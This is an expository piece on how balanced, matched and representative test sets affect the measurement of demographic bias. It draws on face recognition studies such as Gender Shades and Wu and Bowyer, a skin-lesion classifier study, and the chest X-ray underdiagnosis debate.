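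Suppose a tester can test 1,000 people and both groups have an error rate of 10%. With 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, the standard error of the difference between the two measured error rates is 3.2 percentage points. With 500 from each, it is 1.9 points. To get the same precision from a 90–10 sample, the tester would need about 2,800 people.

Equal group sizes don't always give the most precise comparison. Error rates near 50% are harder to estimate precisely than those near zero, so for the model that fails for 3% of group A and 30% of group B, the best split of 1,000 people would be about 270 from group A and 730 from group B.

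The equal split makes the estimate of the overall error rate slightly less precise. If the real mix is 90–10 and both groups have a 10% error rate, a 50–50 sample weighted back to that mix gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for a 90–10 sample. That small loss of precision is worth accepting to measure group B properly.

The sample size in the formula is the number of independent people. A model's results on twenty photographs of one person tend to be right or wrong together, so a face test set with equal numbers of images per group will still give a poor estimate of performance on a group if it includes few people from that group.

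### Gender Shades

The best-known case for balancing group sizes comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found few dark-skinned women in the benchmarks then in use. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity photographs that had been the standard test of face recognition, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% White. One recognition system had a reported accuracy of 97.35% on it, with no breakdown by race or sex.

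Buolamwini and Gebru examined two newer benchmarks. IJB-A was a US government set designed to be geographically diverse, and Adience was a set for testing software that guesses age and gender. They labelled the people in both on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Of the 500 people in IJB-A, 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. An error rate of about 20% measured on 22 people has a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points.

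So they built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because those parliaments had many women and the countries' populations lie towards opposite ends of the skin-type scale. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The four combinations of skin type and sex each make up between 21% and 30% of the set, so it is nearly balanced.

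In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran three commercial products on these portraits. Each product labelled a face as male or female.

| | Share of IJB-A | Share of Adience | Share of the parliaments set | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
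| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru define these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them depend on the mix of women and men. But their published figures are much more consistent with each other if each rate is the share of a group's faces that the product got wrong, which doesn't depend on the mix.

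The weighted mean shows how the older benchmarks could have hidden the problem. Microsoft's overall error on the parliaments set was 6.3%. If its error rate for each group had been the same on IJB-A, its overall error there would have been 2.2%. The corresponding figures for IBM are 12.1% and 5.1%. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the parliaments set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors.

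The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, with less variation in pose, so photo quality might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this on the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. The products still failed most often on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 24% to 36%. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on anyone else. This is weak evidence that it is accurate on lighter-skinned women, since the subset had only about 27 of them, and a product with a true error rate of 10% could get all 27 right by luck.

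Buolamwini and Gebru called their portraits an "optimistic sample" because the subjects had posed under steady light, and they expected higher error rates on everyday photographs. They also warned that skin tone might not fully explain the errors, since darker skin could go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the products' training data.

### Skin tone and hair length

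Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), who were affiliated with Amazon Web Services, later followed up that warning in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They pointed out that almost none of the light-skinned women in the parliaments set had short hair. Dark-skinned women more often did, so a classifier that mistook short-haired women for men would appear to be biased by skin tone.

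The researchers trained two gender classifiers and tested them on a copy of the parliaments set. Both did much worse on dark-skinned women, as the commercial products had. The researchers then used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight synthetic faces that differed in skin tone, hair length and apparent gender, while other features stayed roughly constant within each set. Human annotators judged how each face looked, and the researchers removed images that were unrealistic, ambiguous, or of children or teenagers, leaving 5,335 images.

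On the synthetic faces, changing skin tone had a negligible effect on errors, but apparent gender, hair length, facial hair, make-up and age all affected them. Women with short hair had higher error rates than women with longer hair.

This experiment shows that a test set can have similar numbers of people in every group and still leave the cause of a gap unclear. It doesn't establish that skin tone was irrelevant to the commercial products, which the researchers did not test. Their generator was trained on photographs of mostly White people, and they found that earrings, which they had not controlled, might also have affected the results.

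The cause may not matter much to someone using the software. If short hair leads to more errors and is more common among dark-skinned women, the software will make more errors on them even if skin tone itself has no effect. A test set matched on hair length would hide this difference. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that ordinary photographs give useful information about unequal effects on the people sampled, but add that middle-aged Scandinavian and African politicians are a poor sample of, for example, White and Black Americans.

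### What equal numbers leave unbalanced

After *Gender Shades*, several research groups published face recognition test sets designed for comparing demographic groups. DemogPairs has 600 people in six groups. Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) has 800 people, 100 in each of eight groups, with 25 photographs per person. Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) has 12,000 people in four groups. Wu and Bowyer argue that equalising such numbers does little to make a comparison fair.

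The argument concerns one-to-one matching, in which software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. The software computes a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. The false match rate is the proportion of different-person pairs it accepts, and the false non-match rate is the proportion of same-person pairs it rejects. Because both rates are proportions, adding more people or photographs of the same kind should not change them on average.

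Wu and Bowyer tested this on photographs from VGGFace2, the collection of web images from which BFW was also drawn. For each of eight groups, they took random samples of 200 people with 15 photographs each, 100 people with 20 each, and 50 people with 25 each. The distributions of similarity scores did not differ significantly between the samples, either for pairs of photographs of the same person or for pairs of different people.

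The number of people does matter when software searches a gallery for a face. If each comparison has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false match and the comparisons are independent, a search of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of producing at least one false match, and a search of 10,000 has about a 63% chance. Wu and Bowyer therefore limit their claim to one-to-one matching.

The number of difficult photographs in each group does affect one-to-one matching. In BFW and DemogPairs, average face brightness ranges from less than 10 to over 220, and both underexposure and overexposure lower similarity scores. If one group's photographs are darker or taken more from the side, its error rates will be higher even if the software handles all groups equally well.

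Wrong identity labels can also create a gap. VGGFace2 has some photographs of different people under the same name. Wu and Bowyer compared same-name photographs for 200 randomly chosen names, and many of the scores looked like those of strangers. When software correctly reports that two strangers under one name don't match, the test counts a false non-match. If 5% of one group's supposedly matching pairs and 1% of another's were really pairs of strangers, flawless software would appear to have a four-point gap in false non-match rates. Wu and Bowyer removed 49,468 photographs to reduce such errors, which had not been done for the earlier balanced sets.

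Wu and Bowyer compared false match rates on BFW, on their controlled set BA-test, and on a random sample of VGGFace2 with the same number of people and photographs as BA-test. They chose a threshold for each set so that White men had the same false match rate in all three. The table shows each group's rate as a multiple of the rate for White men.

| | BFW | Random sample of VGGFace2 | BA-test |
|---|---|---|---|
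| White men | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White women | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Black men | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Black women | 36 | 31 | 30 |
| Indian men | 32 | 17 | 14 |
| Indian women | 33 | 27 | 25 |
| Asian men | 23 | 14 | 10 |
| Asian women | 53 | 27 | 16 |

The multiples are safer to use than the rates, because Wu and Bowyer say they fixed the rate for White men at 1 in 10,000 but print it as 0.001, which is 1 in 1,000.

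Asian women have about 53 times as many false matches per comparison as White men on BFW, and 16 times as many on BA-test. The ratio is 27 on the random sample, which has neither equal group sizes nor controlled photographs, so BFW roughly doubles the gap found in the collection it came from. A balanced test set can therefore exaggerate a disparity as well as hide one. Equal group sizes neither caused nor prevented the exaggeration, because they don't affect a group's own rate.

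For Black women, the multiple barely changes across the three sets, and on BA-test it is the highest of any group. Poor photographs may explain much of the disparity for Asian women on BFW, but they explain little of the disparity for Black women.

The BFW figures may also be imprecise, and Wu and Bowyer give no margins of error. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, and with 25 photographs of each person, every pair gives 625 comparisons. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the group would have about 309 false matches. A single pair of lookalikes, or one person filed under two names, could produce more than that. If this happened among the White men, it would shift the threshold and therefore every other number in the column.

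Controlling the photographs did not remove the disparities. For a harder test, Wu and Bowyer selected lower-quality photographs from BA-test, five each of 90 people per group. They ran five face matchers, with the threshold set so that 1 in 100,000 pairs of different people would match. On average, the matchers recognised 95% of pairs of photographs of the same person for White men and 80% for Asian women.

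### Controlled photographs and real ones

To build BA-test, Wu and Bowyer began with roughly three million photographs and kept 177,227, or about 6%. They discarded about a million for low quality, more than 100,000 for blur and more than 500,000 because the face was turned too far from the camera. They then applied further limits on brightness, pose and quality. They also left out older people, because some groups had too few of them. People who use face recognition will often be photographed in conditions that BA-test excludes.

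That matters when one group has a larger share of bad photographs than another. Suppose software fails on 2% of well-lit faces and 20% of dim ones, whatever the person's group. If 5% of group A's photographs and 25% of group B's are dim, the software fails on 2.9% of group A's photographs and 6.5% of group B's. On a test set of well-lit photographs, it fails on 2% for each group. The test correctly shows that the software works equally well for both groups when their photographs are equally good, but in deployment it will still fail more than twice as often for group B.

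This can happen in practice because photographic conditions can depend on the group. Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. If customers' cameras will also produce dim photographs of dark-skinned people, a test that removes such photographs will miss part of the disparity in deployment. Removing them makes the test more accurate if they are dim only because of how someone collected the test set. Medical researchers face the same question when they match patients on age and disease.

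Some controls also come close to removing differences between the groups themselves. Men in BA-test tend to have more of their face visible than women, which Wu and Bowyer think may partly reflect beards. When they compared only pairs of photographs whose visible face areas overlapped by more than 90%, the gap in scores between women and men shrank by an average of 24% for pairs of the same person. For pairs of different people, it shrank by 27% among Black people but more than doubled among Indian people and nearly doubled among White people.

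The tools that measure quality may be biased too. In *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment*, Babnik and Štruc (2022) tested eight methods of scoring image quality with three face recognition models. If a method works well, discarding the photographs it scores lowest should reduce a recognition model's errors. The three methods trained specifically to score faces worked best for White people with all three recognition models. One of these methods was MagFace, which Wu and Bowyer used to filter BA-test. Photographs of people from different groups may therefore not be equally easy to recognise even when their MagFace scores are equal, although it is hard to say which way this would bias BA-test's results.

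A Brazilian team instead kept the difficult images and did not equalise the groups. In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) collected 547,519 video frames of 5,103 elected politicians, who had declared their own race or colour when registering as candidates. The team divided the frames into three levels of difficulty and tested whether each face could be matched to the right person in a gallery of 70,861 official portraits.

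| | Frames | Correct person ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 240,085 | 99.97% |
| Medium | 280,008 | 98.97% |
| Hard | 27,426 | 19.10% |
| All | 547,519 | 95.41% |

Only 5% of the frames were hard, but they produced 88% of the errors. Without them, the model's error rate would have been 0.6% instead of 4.6%. A test set of clear photographs would also have hidden the differences between groups, because the model was almost equally accurate for every group on the easy and medium frames. On the hard frames, it was most accurate for white politicians, less accurate for those who were black or *parda* (a Brazilian census category with no exact English equivalent), and least accurate for those who were indigenous or "yellow", the census term for people of East Asian descent.

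The drop in accuracy on the hard frames is partly circular, because Diano and colleagues defined a frame as hard if its similarity score with the person's own portrait was 0.30 or less, which makes a correct match less likely. The overall figure of 95.41% doesn't have this problem. The ranking of the groups is also unreliable. In a second test, where the right person might be missing from the gallery, indigenous politicians had the highest accuracy instead of one of the lowest. Indigenous people are 0.6% of Brazil's population, and an unbalanced set can easily include too few people from such a small group to measure accuracy for them well.

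Keeping difficult frames does not make the set representative of Brazil, because it contains only politicians and the amount of footage for each group depends on what was available online. But it includes the compression, blur and odd angles of ordinary video, which most balanced face sets leave out.

### A balanced test for skin-lesion models

In some experiments, a balanced test set is clearly the right choice. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) studied how the mix of patients in the training data affects a model that distinguishes malignant from benign skin lesions. They trained models on seven mixes, from all male to all female, and tested them on the same balanced sets. If the test mix had also changed, they could not have told which change caused a difference in overall performance.

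The researchers drew their data from the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin images. After removing duplicates and patients with several images, they had 35,884 lesions. They chose the test images with linear programming, a method for finding the best solution that satisfies a set of constraints. They used it to find the largest possible set with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, of women and men, and of people above and below 60 within each sex. Random sampling would have met those targets only approximately. Each test set for comparing women and men had 1,264 images, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five different random splits.

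When most of the training patients were men, the basic model was better at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones for men than for women. When the training data were evenly split or mostly female, it performed about equally well for both. A similar experiment divided patients into five equally large age brackets. Performance was best for people aged 50 or under and generally declined with age, whether the training data were mostly from younger people, mostly from older people or evenly mixed. Raumanns and colleagues conclude that the gap between the sexes comes mainly from unbalanced training data, but that the gap between age groups has other causes, perhaps wrinkles and pigment changes that make lesions harder to read.

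They chose their test set "to evaluate bias rather than to predict real-life performance", and say that measuring performance in the whole population would need a test set that matches that population.

Half of the test lesions were malignant, compared with 20% (7,074 of 35,884) in the cleaned archive. If a model detected 80% of malignant lesions and wrongly flagged 20% of benign ones, 80% of the lesions it flagged in the balanced set would be malignant, but only about 50% would be at the archive's rate. A clinic's rate could differ from both, since the archive is not a random sample of any clinic's patients.

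Equal numbers also left an imbalance within the age brackets. Among people aged 50 or under, the malignant cases were mostly close to 50, while the benign ones were spread across all ages. A model could therefore do well in that bracket partly by recognising younger skin. Raumanns and colleagues say this makes their results harder to interpret, and it may explain some of the model's success with the youngest patients.

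Even the measured bias did not carry over fully to other data. The researchers tested the same models on 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil and 1,011 images taken through a skin microscope in Italy. All the models performed worse on both sets, and the gap between women and men was smaller on the Italian images than in the original tests. Both sets differ from the archive in equipment, country and patients, so the results cannot show which difference mattered.

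### Face benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the balanced face sets that Wu and Bowyer criticised. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) measures fairness on RFW and BFW, and justifies choosing RFW by arguing that equal numbers of people and images in each group reduce confounding. Wu and Bowyer's results suggest that equal numbers reduce confounding very little.

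Others use synthetic faces, which make equal numbers easy to obtain. *Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks* (2025) introduces a test set called DIF-V, with 27,780 generated images of 926 invented people. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) describe a larger collection of about 150,000 images, meant mainly for training.

Karpukhin and colleagues generated faces in almost exactly equal numbers by age, race and gender, then removed images with visible defects and faces that looked too much alike. These problems were concentrated in combinations of traits that had been rare in their generator's training data, so removing those images upset the balance. On a scale where 0 means perfectly equal shares, the imbalance by age rose from 0.0001 to 0.12. Wu and Bowyer also ended up with very unequal groups after filtering real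 photographs for quality.

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), collected for Sony AI, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas who gave their consent and were paid (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes the set as "demographically balanced". The plan was to have roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but the people who signed up were disproportionately young and of African or Asian ancestry. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe, so the set covers many populations without matching the make-up of any particular one.

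FHIBE records the conditions in which each image was taken, including the lighting, weather, scene, camera and distance. A tester can compare groups under the same lighting to see whether the software itself treats them differently, then weight the results to match the lighting each group will meet in use. This weighting would not be possible if the dim photographs were deleted.

The number of images limits how finely such comparisons can divide people. Dividing FHIBE by age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. At an error rate of 10%, nine independent images give a standard error of 10 percentage points. If several of the images show the same person, the uncertainty is probably larger.

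## The dispute over matched chest X-ray test sets

The dispute over matched chest X-ray test sets began in 2021, when a study found that software for reading the X-rays wrongly cleared patients from under-served groups more often than other patients. Critics replied that the groups also differed in age and in how often they were ill, and later repeated the comparison after matching the groups on both.

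### Sick patients marked as healthy

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network on three public American X-ray collections, separately and combined. MIMIC-CXR comes from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health. Together they hold 707,626 images. The researchers split each collection randomly by patient, so the test data had roughly the same mix of people as the training data.

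The networks predict a range of diseases and a "no finding" label, which means that none of those diseases is present. A false positive for this label is therefore a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call the false positive rate for "no finding" the underdiagnosis rate. They chose this measure because software that sorts patients by urgency could send a wrongly cleared patient to the back of the queue.

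On MIMIC-CXR, the only collection for which they had race and insurance data, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. On CheXpert, women and younger patients again had the highest rates. On ChestX-ray14, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, which may reflect small numbers and the hospital's policy of admitting only patients with illnesses under study.

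Groups with high false positive rates for the "no finding" label tended to have low false negative rates, so the model often missed disease in these groups but seldom called their healthy members sick. A model that was simply less accurate for these groups should make more errors of both kinds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore concluded that the model was selectively underdiagnosing them, and perhaps amplifying doctors' existing tendency to do the same.

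### Population, prevalence and annotation shift

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, read the same pattern differently. A low false negative rate is a high true positive rate, so in these groups both the true and the false positive rates were high. That is what one would expect from applying a single threshold to groups whose patients differ, and the 2021 study had used one threshold for everyone. Bernhardt and colleagues described three kinds of difference that could be at work:

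- Population shift is a difference in who the patients are. Most are White, for instance, and the racial groups differ in age.
- Prevalence shift is a difference in how common each disease is.
- Annotation shift is a difference in how the labels were made, as when doctors miss a disease more often in one group and the records call its sick members healthy.

Age and prevalence are closely linked in these data. In CheXpert, the "no finding" label applies to 7% of scans from White women over 40 and 9% of those from Asian and Black women over 40. Among women under 40, the figures are 15% for White women, 14% for Asian women and 21% for Black women.

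Such differences can produce unequal error rates. Suppose an X-ray has ambiguous features that are twice as common in healthy people as in sick ones. For a White woman over 40, these features raise the odds of being healthy from 7:93 to 14:93, a probability of 13%. For a White woman under 40, they raise the odds from 15:85 to 30:85, or 26%. If the model can roughly estimate a patient's age and clears anyone with more than a 20% chance of being healthy, it clears only the younger woman. This is a correct use of the evidence, but the model will clear more young people than old people, including more of those who are sick.

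The model learns this pattern from its training data, and equalising base rates in the test set afterwards does not remove it. The main disagreement is over whether it counts as bias. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had argued in their original article that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs, because the wrongly cleared patients are at a disadvantage either way. Bernhardt and colleagues wanted to know the cause first, because the remedy depends on it. Resampling, reweighting or adjusted thresholds can correct for population and prevalence shift, while annotation shift may require doctors to relabel the images.

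Annotation shift also makes the test itself unreliable. Suppose 100 people in a group are sick but 20 of them are recorded as healthy. A model that has learned the same mistake classifies those 20 as healthy, and the test counts all 20 as correct. If the model also classifies 16 of the other 80 as healthy, its measured underdiagnosis rate is 20%, but its true rate is 36%. A better model that recognised the 20 as sick would be marked wrong on them.

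Bernhardt and colleagues saw a contradiction in the idea that the models copied doctors' mistakes. The measured gaps are trustworthy only if the test labels are largely right, but the training labels come from the same source, so they would be largely right too and the model could not have learned its bias from them. This is a good objection, but it doesn't rule out other causes, since a model trained on perfectly accurate labels can still classify too many sick young people as healthy. Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed out that software had extracted the labels from written radiology reports. When checked against radiologists' own labels, the software's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was as low as 0.76 for "no finding".

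*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) was a second published criticism, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both. According to *Diagnosis*, a news article in *The Pathologist* (Lee, 2022), they agreed with several points about prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data, and the software that assigned the "no finding" label. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before using such models on patients.

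### Matching the patients

The three critics and a fourth colleague then tried a matched comparison in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). They used 127,118 scans from CheXpert and 183,207 from MIMIC-CXR, all from patients who identified as White, Asian or Black. White patients accounted for 78% of the CheXpert scans and 77% of the MIMIC-CXR scans. Black patients accounted for 7% and 19%, and were on average several years younger than the others.

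The team trained one network on each collection and tested it on scans from other patients, 38,240 in CheXpert and 55,262 in MIMIC-CXR. They looked at two labels, "no finding" and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). For each label they set a single threshold that gave a false positive rate of 20% across all patients, then measured that rate in each racial group.

Next they built matched test sets by sampling scans from the original test sets with replacement, so the same scan could appear more than once. In the matched sets, the three racial groups had equal numbers of scans, similar ages and the same disease prevalence. The table shows the false positive rates before and after matching.

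| Label and collection | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", CheXpert | Original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| | Matched | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| "No finding", MIMIC-CXR | Original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| | Matched | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | Original | 21% | 19% | 16% |
| | Matched | 21% | 21% | 18% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | Original | 22% | 20% | 15% |
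| | Matched | 22% | 22% | 16% |

Matching removed the racial gap for "no finding" on CheXpert and most of it on MIMIC-CXR. Glocker and colleagues suggested that the original gap on CheXpert came mainly from statistical differences between the groups in the test set, not from bias in the model. The gaps for pleural effusion remained.

The matched figures look more precise than they are. The 95% interval for Black patients' "no finding" rate on CheXpert is 21% to 24% on the original scans and 19% to 20% on the matched scans. Drawing the same scans repeatedly adds no new patients, so the true uncertainty can hardly have shrunk that much.

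### What changed the error rates

Equalising the prevalence of "no finding" could not have closed the gap by itself, because sampling at random within each race and outcome doesn't change error rates at a fixed threshold. Either the threshold changed, or matching changed which sick patients were in each group.

Glocker and colleagues probably did reset the threshold, because the overall false positive rate is 20% in all four matched comparisons. (The matched groups are equal in size and prevalence, so the overall rate is the simple average of the three groups' rates.) But lowering a single threshold raises every group's false positive rate or leaves it unchanged, and raising the threshold does the reverse. A new threshold therefore can't explain why, on MIMIC-CXR, the "no finding" rate rose by one point for White patients and two for Asian patients but fell by four for Black patients.

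*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), an earlier version of the article, also reports CheXpert results for a network with a different design, ResNet-34. After matching, the network's "no finding" rate fell from 21% to 19% for Black patients and rose from 20% to 21% for White patients. The relative shift of three points is the same as for the main network, but ResNet-34 had almost no gap before matching, so matching left Black patients with a slightly lower rate than White patients. Matching can therefore appear to remove a gap or create one, depending on the model.

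The age mix is the most obvious remaining explanation. In the original test sets, Black patients were on average seven years younger than White patients in CheXpert and five years younger in MIMIC-CXR. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reported that the "no finding" false positive rate on MIMIC differed by around 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Spread evenly over the 55 or so years between the two groups, that is about 0.4 points a year. If the models in Glocker and colleagues' study behaved similarly, age would account for nearly all of the gap on CheXpert, about two and a half points, but only about two of the six points on MIMIC-CXR.

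Differences in the kinds of illness may account for much of the rest of the gap. In the MIMIC-CXR test set, pleural effusion appears in 38% of the scans from sick White patients and 26% of those from sick Black patients. Effusion seems to be easier to recognise than some other conditions, since Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found it less common among wrongly cleared patients than among sick patients in general. If the model never cleared anyone with an effusion and treated all other sick patients alike, this difference alone would produce a gap of about three and a half points. That figure is an upper limit, and it overlaps with the effect of age because younger people have different illnesses. Matching on age changes the mix of illnesses somewhat, and matching on the prevalence of effusion would change it directly.

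These are rough estimates from published averages, but they help explain the result. The gap closed because the matched sets compared Black and White patients who were sick in more similar ways and at more similar ages. This is evidence against the model treating otherwise similar patients differently because of race. But a model that clears sick young people too often will still harm a racial group whose patients are younger, so the result doesn't rule out a problem with the model.

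### The gap that patients meet

Glocker and colleagues described their matched sets as "representative of the population-of-interest". Neither hospital has equal numbers of White, Asian and Black patients with similar ages and equal rates of illness. The original test set more closely resembles the patients on whom either hospital would use the model.

The original MIMIC-CXR test set has 6,891 scans from Black patients that were not labelled "no finding". At a false positive rate of 25%, the model wrongly clears about 1,720 of them. At the White patients' rate of 19%, it would clear about 1,310. The patients behind the roughly 410 extra scans might wait longer for treatment, whether the higher rate is due to their race, their age or their disease.

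Auditors can use the original test set to measure the gap among the hospital's patients and the matched set to help explain it. Reporting only the matched rates, 20% for White patients and 21% for Black patients, would hide most of the deployment disparity. But if auditors reported only the original rates, they might conclude that the model was responding to race when it was mostly responding to age and illness.

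Knowing the cause can help a hospital choose a remedy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues opposed setting a separate threshold for each racial group, partly because racial categories have unclear boundaries and small groups provide too little data to set a threshold reliably. If age accounts for much of the racial gap, the hospital could instead set thresholds by age, which every patient record contains, or train the model on more sick young people. It would then need to repeat the test on its ordinary patients to see whether the gap had narrowed.

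Even on the original test set, the direction of the bias depends on the measure. The MIMIC-CXR model is more likely to clear a sick Black patient than a sick White patient. But at the published error rates, about 36% of the scans it clears for Black patients come from sick patients, compared with about 39% for White patients. This is because a larger share of the Black patients in the data are healthy, so a "no finding" result is more often correct for them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues saw the same reversal for women and younger people. They still prioritized the underdiagnosis rate because it describes what happens to people who need treatment.

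### Gaps that survived matching

On the original CheXpert scans, the model missed 29% of pleural effusions in Black patients and 23% in White patients. On the matched scans it missed 28% and 22%, so the gap stayed at six percentage points. On MIMIC-CXR, the gap was five points both before and after matching. Differences in age and prevalence therefore explain little of the gap.

Matching also made a difference between Black and White patients clearer in CheXpert. The model's AUROC for effusion, a measure of how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, was 0.86 for both groups on the original scans, but 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients on the matched scans. Glocker and colleagues concluded that the models were worse at detecting effusion in Black patients, but the MIMIC-CXR results don't support this. The matched AUROC in that dataset was 0.90 for Black patients and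 0.89 for White patients. The MIMIC-CXR model ranked Black patients at least as well as White patients but still missed more of their effusions, which suggests that the shared threshold was too strict for Black patients.

A gap between the sexes also appeared in the matched scans, where the CheXpert model correctly cleared 78% of healthy women and 82% of healthy men. On the original scans, it had cleared 79% of both. Matching patients by race and age had changed the mix of women and men being compared.

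Matched sets are particularly useful for comparing models, because every model is tested on the same scans. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined a proprietary foundation model, a large network that other developers can adapt to their own tasks. They trained three classifiers on its output and compared them with the ordinary network trained on CheXpert. They scored each model by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. For pleural effusion, the three classifiers scored 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than their average across all groups. For "no finding", they scored 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women. The ordinary network's gaps were smaller on the same scans, so the larger gaps came from building on the foundation model.

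In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also found that matching removed only some gaps. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels and six training methods. The false negative or false positive rates of their standard models differed by as much as 30 points between age groups. They then balanced a test set so that every combination of age and race had the same share of patients and the same disease prevalence. Some gaps narrowed, including the racial gap for "no finding" and the age gap for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), but significant gaps remained.

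The narrowing for "no finding" agrees with Glocker and colleagues' result. The narrowing of the age gap for cardiomegaly is harder to interpret. Balancing the age groups by race changes only their racial mix, which seems unlikely to have a large effect on how often a model misses an enlarged heart. A change in the threshold may explain the narrowing instead. Yang and colleagues generally used the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, and that threshold depends on prevalence. If they recalculated it for the balanced set, part of the improvement would disappear at the threshold they had used for the original patients.

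### From one hospital to another

Fairness measured on a test set from the hospital that supplied the training data may also not carry over to other hospitals, whether or not the test set's groups match. Yang and colleagues tested their MIMIC-CXR models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate on MIMIC-CXR were consistently more accurate on the other collections, but fairness did not transfer as reliably. For each of 16 combinations of label and demographic attribute, the researchers measured how the models' fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR correlated with their gaps on the new data. In five combinations the correlation was negative, so models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps on the new data. In three more it was positive but weak, below 0.5.

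The correlation varied widely by task. It was 0.98 for effusion and age, so an in-house test would have been an excellent guide, but −0.50 for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and the combination of sex and race.

A model can also show a gap at a new hospital that was nearly absent at the original one. One of Yang and colleagues' models, trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding", had false positive rates for women and men that differed by only 0.1 points on the CheXpert test set. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Rebalancing the CheXpert test set by sex or prevalence would not have revealed how differently the new hospital's data would affect the two groups.

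Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's data and found that the racial gaps depended on the test data. Black patients had a "no finding" false positive rate of 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR, whichever of the two datasets the model had been trained on. They took this as a sign that the make-up of the test sets was responsible. The result fits that explanation, but both models had learned from American hospitals where younger patients were more often healthy, so both could also tend to label young people "no finding".

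For an unfamiliar hospital, Yang and colleagues suggest choosing a model whose internal features contain little information about patients' demographics. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, label and attribute, models chosen this way had smaller gaps between demographic groups, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap on their original data. The approach helps when no data from the new hospital are available, but the hospital can't use it to predict how large its own gap will be.

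### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both kinds of test set. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) measured the difference in underdiagnosis between the best- and worst-served groups. Training a model on synthetic X-rays before real ones reduced that gap on CheXpert from 12.3 to 9.9 points, although the 95% intervals overlap.

*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, including Glocker, 2026) used a matched test set from MIMIC-CXR to compare three ways of adapting the foundation model Rad-DINO to detect eight conditions. The most elaborate method had the best overall AUROC for every condition, but it widened some gaps between groups and narrowed others.

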